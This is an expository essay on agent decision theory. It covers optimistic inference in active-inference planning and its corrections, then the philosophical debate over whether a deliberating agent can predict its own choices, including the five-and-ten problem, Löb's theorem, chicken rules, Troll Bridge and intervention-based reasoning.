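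The method can go wrong when the outcome also depends on something the agent doesn't control. Suppose that a box already holds either +2 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent can take the box or a sure 1. The box is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take the sure 1. At temperature 1, exact conditioning on success gives the box a value of

$$\log\left(\tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{-1}\right) \approx 1.36$$

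and gives the agent this belief about its contents, supposing that it takes the box:

$$P(\text{good}\mid \text{take the box, success}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2+e^{-1}} \approx 0.95$$

If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, the agent now takes the box with probability 0.59. Averaged over both actions, the agent's probability that the box is good has risen from 0.50 to 0.77, although nobody has looked inside.

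In a standard POMDP, a plan can't change the agent's belief about the present, because the factors for future states and observations sum to one. The factor for success doesn't sum to one, because the agent has already fixed its value as "true". Like a sensor reading, it therefore changes the agent's belief about the present, making hidden states in which the plan would succeed more probable. A plan also changes the policy-evidential agent's belief about the present, but that agent treats the plan as evidence of what might have caused it, whereas this one treats a success that hasn't happened as evidence.

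The same thing happens if a coin toss after the choice determines the contents of the box. The agent then predicts a lucky toss. Nuijten and colleagues call this problem *optimistic inference* and cite a 2018 tutorial by the computer scientist Sergey Levine that discusses it.

The value of 1.36 has another interpretation. Watson and colleagues describe risk-sensitive control, in which a controller deliberately replaces the average reward with

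$$\lambda \log E\big[e^{\,r/\lambda}\big]$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the controller seek risk, and a negative one makes it avoid risk. The box is worth 1.93 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.61 at a temperature of 10, so an agent that pursues reward more single-mindedly is more optimistic. A gambler who enjoys risk could also value the box at 1.36 and still know that the odds are even. The agent that conditions on success makes the same choice but gets the odds wrong, which can mislead it in any other decision that depends on what is in the box.

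### Inferring only the actions

The remedy is to let the assumption of success change only the agent's actions. Nuijten and colleagues describe such a correction by Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, based on the fact that an agent can't control the noise in its environment.

For a single choice, restrict the approximate distribution to $Q(s,a) = P(s)\,q(a)$. The agent's belief about the hidden state, $P(s)$, stays fixed, and the agent can adjust only $q(a)$. At temperature 1, the variational free energy is then, apart from a constant,

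$$\sum_a q(a)\left[\ln\frac{q(a)}{P(a)} - \sum_s P(s)\,r(s,a)\right]$$

and the best choice of $q$ is

$$q(a) \propto P(a)\,\exp\Big(\sum_s P(s)\,r(s,a)\Big)$$

The exponent now contains the ordinary average reward, so the box gets its true value of 0.5. The agent takes the box with probability 0.38, and the probability that the box is good stays at 0.5. At a lower temperature, the agent would almost never take it.

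In a longer plan, the transition probabilities must also stay fixed, and each $q(a_t\mid h_t)$ may depend only on the history the agent will have by then. If $q$ could also depend on the hidden state, the two-door agent would value opening a door immediately at 1, since it could "choose" whichever door has the prize. In fact, the agent can expect at most 0.5 if its choice of door depends on nothing it learns, and at most 0.8 if the choice depends on the cue.

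Nuijten and colleagues compared the uncorrected and corrected methods in a grid where an agent that sees only the nine squares around it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In 100 episodes, the uncorrected method succeeded 4% of the time and the corrected one 89%. Adding credit for information didn't change the success rate, because the agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around. In the Reactivity Maze, however, the corrected method earned less on average (0.18, compared with 0.33). The uncorrected method always ended in the safe place, while the corrected one sometimes risked going to the goal without reading the cue. Neither result isolates the effect of optimism. The paper attributes the failures in the grid to difficulty coordinating the steps of a long plan.

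Nuijten and colleagues also propose a way to plan that minimizes variational free energy throughout, with no separate search procedure. They add prior probabilities that favour informative plans, and prove that the quantity to minimize then splits into two parts:

$$F = E\big[G\big] + \text{complexity}$$

The complexity term measures how far the agent's predictions depart from its model of the world. It puts a price on optimistic predictions but doesn't forbid them. Suppose the agent may choose its own forecast $q(x)$ of what it will find in the box, where $p(x)$ is the model's forecast and $\hat p(x)$ is its preference, proportional to $e^{r}$. The forecast that minimizes the sum is

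$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{p(x)\,\hat p(x)}$$

which gives the good outcome a probability of 0.82. This is a calculation from their formula, and it assumes that the agent sees the contents clearly when it opens the box. If the designer instead requires the forecast to match the model, the probability stays at 0.5 and the complexity is zero.

Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, had already described this tension. They compare two versions of active inference. In one, the agent's preferences are part of its model of future observations and bias its predictions towards what it wants to happen. In the other, which uses expected free energy, the preferences only affect how probable each plan is, so the agent predicts each plan's consequences without optimism. Its preferences can still affect its beliefs when it averages over plans. The formula for a plan's probability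 has the same form in both versions but uses different quantities.

### How a preferred plan changes beliefs about the present

The action-unaware agent weights each action sequence by $e^{-\mathcal F-G}$ when it averages its beliefs about the state. What it believes about where it is now therefore depends on $G$, which scores the future, as well as on $\mathcal F$, which scores the fit to past observations. In the two-room example, the agent didn't know whether it had stayed or switched, and it gave room L a probability of 0.27 after reading "R". Suppose now that it has one sequence for each possibility, and that the one with "stay" has a $G$ lower by 1. This could be because the agent would like to be in L, and staying would probably have left it there. The weights of the two sequences become $0.35\,e^{1} \approx 0.95$ for "stay" and 0.62 for "switch", so

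$$P(L) = \frac{0.95\times0.571 + 0.62\times0.105}{0.95+0.62} \approx 0.39$$

The agent has made no new observation. Larger differences in $G$ have larger effects:

| How much lower $G$ is for "stay" | Probability that it stayed | Probability that it is in L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

With a difference of 3, the agent concludes that it is probably in the room it wants to be in. The probability it assigns to L can't exceed 0.57, which is what it would assign if it were certain that it had stayed. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not from experiments. In the mazes of *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, the agents always saw which tile they were on, so $G$ could barely distort their beliefs about their location. It could distort them more if the sensors were noisy, or if a designer multiplied $G$ by a constant such as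 16, which would turn a difference of only 0.2 into 3.2.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* notes that these averaged beliefs should come to match the agent's preferences as it learns. That is reasonable for future states, since an agent that usually gets what it wants should predict that it will, and it needs $G$ to predict its own next actions. But usually getting what it wants gives the agent no reason to believe that it is already in the preferred state.

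The agent chose its past actions for their low $G$, so the $G$ it calculated at the time is evidence about what it did. If it had strongly favoured switching, it would have good reason to think that it switched. But the rule uses a new $G$, which the agent calculates after its latest observation and which covers only the steps still to come. The new $G$ did not influence the agent's past choices, so this reasoning does not justify the rule.

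### Keeping the score of a plan out of state beliefs

The agent can avoid this by treating the two parts of each sequence separately. It uses $\mathcal F$ to judge which past actions it took, and then, for each possible past, uses $G$ to predict what it will do next:

$$Q(\text{past}) \propto e^{-\mathcal F}, \qquad Q(\text{future}\mid\text{past}) \propto e^{-G}$$

The agent averages its beliefs about present and past states using only the first distribution, so in the two-room example the probability of L stays at 0.27 however much the agent wants to be there. It can still plan as well as before. In the earlier example with four sequences, the probability of switching next is still 0.61.

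The agent has to remove $G$ from the sequence probabilities in its learning rule as well as in its state beliefs. Otherwise, with a difference of 1 in $G$, it would assign 61% of the latest transition to "stay" instead of 36%. If that happened repeatedly, the agent's preferences would distort its model of what its actions do.

Removing $G$ may not be enough if the agent uses approximate inference, because $\mathcal F$ can also depend on planned actions. With exact inference, all action sequences would have the same $\mathcal F$ before the agent has acted, since they share a single observation. But in the 3×3 grid of *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, the best routes already had a relatively low $\mathcal F$ at that point, which the paper attributes to the agents being more certain of where those routes would lead. Parr and Friston's formulas show how this can happen. The free energy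 of a sequence includes a complexity term for future states, which measures how far the agent's beliefs about them depart from what its transition probabilities predict. This term can stay above zero when the agent treats the states at different times as independent. The agent therefore needs a version of $\mathcal F$ that stops at the present to judge its past.

Keeping a record of past actions is a simpler way to remove the problem. An action-aware agent starts every plan from the same belief about the present, so averaging over plans can't change that belief, whatever the plans' scores.

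In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues describe an agent that first infers the hidden states from its observations and known actions. It then uses two separate distributions for the future. The *forecast* starts from the inferred state and predicts what each plan would lead to, and the *target* describes the agent's preferences. Champion and colleagues criticize the common practice of writing preferences as $P(o)$, because the same symbol can also mean the probability of an observation under the agent's model.

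They also show that an agent can't always combine its preferences with its model of its sensors. The two-room agent's sensor is right with probability 0.75, so no distribution over the rooms would make it read "L" more than 75% of the time. The agent's preference of 0.9 for that reading can therefore serve as a goal but not as a forecast.

An agent can separate inference from planning and still minimize variational free energy in both stages. It first adjusts its beliefs about past and present states to fit its observations, and then holds those beliefs fixed while it adjusts the probabilities of its future actions. Separating the stages therefore doesn't have to give up one of the attractions of active inference. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that robots should perceive, learn, plan and act by minimizing a single quantity, instead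 of relying on subsystems that engineers design separately, but it doesn't compare such robots with others.

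## Whether an agent can predict a choice it is still making

An agent's self-model can cover the choice it is making now as well as its later ones. Joint AIXI, for example, assigns a probability to each of its options while it is still comparing them. Some philosophers deny that a deciding agent should have such probabilities. Isaac Levi, one of them, coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

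The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, states as a rule that a decision model must not contain probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. He accepts that someone may call it very unlikely that they will wear shorts outdoors next winter, but he takes this to mean that they will probably not face a situation in which shorts would be best. He considers the remark out of place once they have to decide whether to put the shorts on. Levi also limits the view to the present choice, and allows people to predict their own later choices as they would predict anyone else's. The view is therefore no objection to sophisticated inference, as long as the agent predicts only its later actions.

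The rule also applies to events that depend on the act. After switching and reading "R", the two-room agent expects to be in L next with probability 0.10 if it stays and 0.82 if it switches. Suppose it also had an overall probability of 0.46 for being in L next. Anyone could then work out how likely it thinks it is to switch:

$$P(\text{switch})=\frac{0.46-0.10}{0.82-0.10}=0.5$$

So under Spohn's rule, the agent cannot assign an overall probability to its next location until it has chosen an action. A standard POMDP already follows this rule because it predicts the next state only for a given action.

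People who defend the slogan may be making any of three claims, which need different arguments: that such probabilities cannot exist, that they are useless for choosing, or that they do harm.

### Betting on one's own act

The case against an agent having probabilities for a choice it is still making starts from the idea that bets reveal probabilities. If you would pay up to \$6 for a ticket that pays \$10 if it rains, your probability for rain is 0.6. Only the ratio of price to prize matters, at least for small sums.

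Spohn argues that this fails when you bet on your own act. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) illustrates the argument with numbers that fit the following story. You would rather stay at home than go to a concert, but you would go for more than \$4. Someone offers you a bet that costs \$10 and pays \$15 if you go. The bet is worth taking, because you can go to the concert and gain \$5. A bet that costs \$4 and pays \$6 would gain you only \$2, so you refuse it and stay at home. Both bets have the same ratio of cost to payout, so if they were about rain, you would have the same reason to accept either.

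Levi gives a different version of the argument. Suppose an agent prefers act A to act B, and can buy a bet that pays 10 units if it does A. It can do either act with or without the bet, and doing A with the bet is the best of these four options at any price below 10. If the agent's probability for A is the highest price it would pay divided by the prize, that probability is 1. Levi also holds that an agent cannot choose an act it is certain it won't perform. B was therefore never an option, and rules of rational choice would have no options to rule out.

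Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but should not accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether it will do A shouldn't pay 9.99 for the bet alone. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that his example rules out such doubts, because the agent chooses the bet and the act together.

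Levi is right about his example, but the example weakens the argument from betting. If the agent chooses the bet and the act together, the price it will pay reflects its control over the act, not what it expected before anyone offered the bet. Likewise, a cold thermometer can cool a small cup of tea, but the tea had a temperature beforehand. Rabinowicz concludes that the link between probabilities and bets is looser than the argument assumes. In a 2002 reply to Levi, the philosopher James Joyce concludes that an agent's probabilities for its own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent.

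Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could, in principle, measure an agent's probabilities for its own actions. The agent agrees to trade a bet on A at a fixed price without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. If the bet pays 10 and the agent's probability for A is 0.7, it expects to gain nothing from either buying or selling at a price of 7. At a price of 6, it expects to gain 1 if it buys and lose 1 if it sells. An agent that judges the arrangement by the side with the lower expected gain will accept only a price of 7, which reveals that its probability for A is 0.7. The arrangement gives the agent no new reason to do A, because it doesn't know which side it will be on. But even a slight hint about the side would give it such a reason, so Rabinowicz doesn't recommend the method in practice.

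In his 2007 paper, Levi says he never meant to call such probabilities incoherent without further assumptions. An agent can have them, but he thinks they are useless for deliberation.

Whether an agent can have probabilities for a choice it is still making also depends on what counts as a probability and what counts as an agent. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, examine the theory of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. In that theory, a gamble on "I will accept gamble A" only adds a fixed sum to the value of accepting A, so it reveals no degree of belief. But Liu and Price also imagine a phone assistant that predicts its owner's choices from the owner's past behaviour. If the owner and the phone count as one agent, that agent has probabilities for its own choices. A designer can likewise run a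 predictor alongside a planning program, so these probabilities can exist for artificial agents, but the designer still has to decide whether the planner should use them.

### Are they useful?

Spohn argues that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is. The formulas for evidential and causal value support this, because neither contains the act's probability, $P(a)$, by itself. Joyce agrees that nobody should reason "I will probably do this, so I should".

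Joyce nevertheless thinks these probabilities help explain how people act. In his model, you become more confident that you will decide on A as A comes to look better than the alternatives, and you have decided once you are certain. The belief makes itself true, so it isn't wishful thinking. Liu and Price point out that Ramsey would call the same mental state an intention instead of a belief, and they think much of the disagreement is about words.

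Rabinowicz describes a more practical use. If an option looks poor and the agent is unlikely to choose it anyway, the agent can save time by giving it less thought. He also mentions the problem known as Death in Damascus, where the agent's probability for its own act affects which act looks best. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where he will be and will wait there. Suppose Death's predictions are right 90% of the time, and let $x$ be the man's probability that he will flee. Then

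$$P(\text{Death in Aleppo})=0.9x+0.1(1-x)=0.1+0.8x$$

If the man reasons causally, he treats Death's location as settled, so his chance of surviving is $0.1+0.8x$ if he stays and $0.9-0.8x$ if he flees. When $x$ is 0.8, these chances are 0.74 and 0.26, so he leans towards staying. That lowers $x$, and when it reaches 0.2 the chances are reversed and fleeing looks better. The two options look equally good only when $x$ is 0.5.

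The man needs $x$ to make this calculation. Levi could reject the problem for this reason, as he does Newcomb's problem. In the version Everitt and colleagues use, for example, the prior probability of the million and the predictor's accuracy together imply that the agent takes one box with probability 0.5. Levi concludes that an agent with such probabilities isn't really deciding.

This is a bigger problem for a causal agent than for some evidential ones. The causal agent uses $P(s)$, and if the state is correlated with the choice, $P(s)$ and $P(s\mid a)$ together determine $P(a)$. An evidential agent uses only $P(s\mid a)$, which Rabinowicz thinks it could have without assigning a probability to the act. But Jeffrey's own version of the evidential theory violates the rule.

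Spohn's rule also conflicts with parts of game theory. In 1987 Robert Aumann derived an equilibrium from the assumption that all players assign the same prior probabilities to every combination of moves. Those combinations include each player's own move, so the assumption breaks the rule. The universe models of Meulemans and colleagues break it too.

### Gaps in an agent's beliefs

Forbidding an agent to assign probabilities to a choice it is still making also causes problems. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that these probabilities are legitimate and that banning them would damage the foundations of Bayesian reasoning. Suppose you give yourself a 0.5 chance of choosing red wine tonight. If Spohn and Levi are right, you lose that probability when you start deliberating and have one again only after you choose, although a Bayesian is supposed to change beliefs only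 in response to evidence. You would also lack probabilities for events that depend on your choice. In another of Hájek's examples, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq. He could then have no probability for her being worried until he had made up his mind.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, respond that such gaps are common whenever updating takes time. Their example is Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, but she doesn't have a new figure yet. The comparison answers the complaint that gaps are strange, but it doesn't show that deciding must create one, because someone choosing a wine may have received no new evidence.

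Liu and Price base a further argument on the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. A guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast with your breakfast, and then whether you expect to order toast today. While you are still deciding, you would normally answer the second question by thinking about whether you want toast, not by studying your past orders. On this account, a person who takes responsibility for a choice learns what they will do by deciding, rather than by predicting it from evidence.

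This is a plausible account of making a decision, but it still allows most of what a self-model does. Liu and Price accept that you could remember an earlier forecast or hear one from your phone. They exclude only an evidence-based forecast that takes the place of deciding. Joyce accepts something close to this, since he thinks a deliberating agent is free to ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do. In *Deliberation and prediction*, a response to Hájek, Vavova similarly describes the disputed thesis as the claim that taking such evidence into account is irrational. One can reject that claim in Death in Damascus and still accept it in the toast case.

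### Division by zero

A moderate probability does no harm if the agent doesn't treat it as a reason to act. For example, an agent that gives "switch" a probability of 0.7 can still compare switching with staying. But suppose it becomes certain that it will switch before it has compared them. To evaluate staying by conditioning, it has to calculate

$$P(e\mid \text{stay})=\frac{P(e,\text{stay})}{P(\text{stay})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

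If an agent is already certain that it won't stay, it can't evaluate staying by conditioning on it, because conditioning on an event with probability zero is undefined. This certainty is harmless once the agent has finished comparing its options, since it no longer needs to evaluate staying.

A deterministic agent that knows its own program and inputs could become certain too early by working out what it will do, but it can't always work this out. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that a free agent's choice may sometimes be impossible to predict even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. One example would be a program that does the opposite of whatever a reflective oracle predicts, which forces the oracle to answer at random. An outside observer could predict the program correctly if the program had no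 access to the prediction. But the program has access to any prediction it makes about itself, and would do the opposite.

Ramsey held that a person can have a degree of belief in $q$ given $p$ without having one in $p$. If $P(e\mid a)$ is a basic quantity and not a ratio, the agent never divides by zero. The transition and observation probabilities of a POMDP work this way. But if the agent is certain that it won't take an action, the rest of its beliefs don't constrain what it may expect from that action, so these conditional probabilities have to come from somewhere else, such as a causal model.

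### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can have the same trouble without any probabilities. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of the world, which simply pays it whatever it takes. Let $A$ be the bill it takes and $U$ the money it gets. The agent spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form

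$$(A=5\rightarrow U=x)\ \text{ and }\ (A=10\rightarrow U=y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

This looks like a sensible program, but if the search is long enough, the agent takes the \$5. Let $S$ be the statement with $x=5$ and $y=0$, and suppose that the agent can find a proof of $S$:

1. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the \$5.
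2. The world pays it \$5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the \$10. In logic, an "if–then" statement with a false "if" part counts as true, so the second half of $S$ is true as well.

So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true. The agent's proof system can verify this argument, because it contains both programs. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$. The agent therefore finds a proof of $S$ and takes the \$5.

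The agent has made no logical error, and everything it has proved is true. Because it takes the \$5, "if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0" is true, but so are "if it takes the \$10, it gets \$10" and "if it takes the \$10, it gets \$1 million". None of these statements describes what *would* happen if it took the \$10, which is what the agent needs to know. Searching longer for a proof doesn't help, since with a short search the agent would have found none and taken the \$10.

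### Occasional random actions

One remedy is to make the agent act at random occasionally, say by picking one of the two bills at random in 1% of its decisions. Every action then has a positive probability, so the agent can condition on any of them. The proof of $S$ also fails, because the agent will sometimes take the \$10 and get \$10, whatever it has proved.

With this remedy, an agent that otherwise takes the \$10 will take the wrong bill in 0.5% of its decisions and lose an average of only 2.5 cents per decision. The remedy would do far more harm if the other option were driving off a cliff.

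Random trials can also mislead an agent about its deliberate choices. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the agent's program but can't foresee its random choices. If the agent normally takes both boxes, it finds the opaque box empty whenever it randomly takes only that one, so it learns that taking one box pays nothing. If it normally takes one box, it gets \$1,001,000 whenever it randomly takes both, so it learns that taking both pays more. The trials favour taking both boxes either way, although an agent that reliably takes one ends up richer. Random choices are no evidence about what is already in the box, so the trials measure only what the action causes, which an evidential theorist would regard as the wrong quantity.

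### Required uncertainty about oneself

A designer could instead require the agent to stay uncertain about its choice without ever acting at random, for example by stopping it from giving any option a probability below 0.001. All the conditional probabilities are then defined, but the agent may still draw a bad conclusion from them. Suppose an agent that usually takes the \$5 believes that, if it ever took the \$10, there would be a 90% chance that a fault had moved its arm and that it would drop the money. It then expects to get only \$1 on average from taking the \$10, so it keeps taking the \$5. Its belief may even be correct, because an agent that never deliberately chooses the \$10 might take it only when something has gone wrong.

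Researchers have proposed a rule called "playing chicken with the universe" for agents that reason by proof. If the agent ever proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove from the world's program that taking the \$10 pays \$10. If it could also prove that taking the \$10 pays \$0, the two proofs would show that it doesn't take the \$10. The rule would then make it take the \$10, so the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no proof that taking the \$10 pays \$0, as long as the agent checks thoroughly enough before it compares its options.

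The drawback of this rule is that the agent can't prove in advance what it will do, even when this would be useful. If its proof system is faulty, the rule could also make it do something terrible just because it had "proved" that it wouldn't.

Demski's Troll Bridge problem shows that the rule doesn't remove every bad proof. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses because its proof system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to a loss. If it crosses anyway, its proofs must contradict each other, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does lead to a loss. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to a loss. It never crosses, although its proof system is consistent and the bridge would have been safe.

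### Interventions

The agent can avoid both the division by zero and the misleading proofs by treating each option as an intervention. It takes the world's program, replaces the call to its own program with a fixed action, and calculates the result. If the action is 5, the result is \$5, and if the action is 10, the result is \$10. The calculation doesn't use the agent's own program, so what the agent can prove or predict about itself doesn't affect the result.

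Spohn's rule leads to the same conclusion. In a later text, Spohn argues that a model without probabilities for acts must treat those acts as uncaused within the model. Asking what might cause them would mean switching from the standpoint of someone deciding to that of an observer. The planner can follow Spohn's rule while a separate part of the agent predicts the choice for other purposes, such as deciding how much time to spend on each option.

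To use interventions, the agent must know where its choice takes effect, which is harder when its program runs in more than one place. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the world's program calls the agent's program once for each player. Defecting gives the higher payoff if the agent replaces only its own call with a fixed action, but cooperating does if it replaces both. The world's program doesn't determine which calls the agent should replace.
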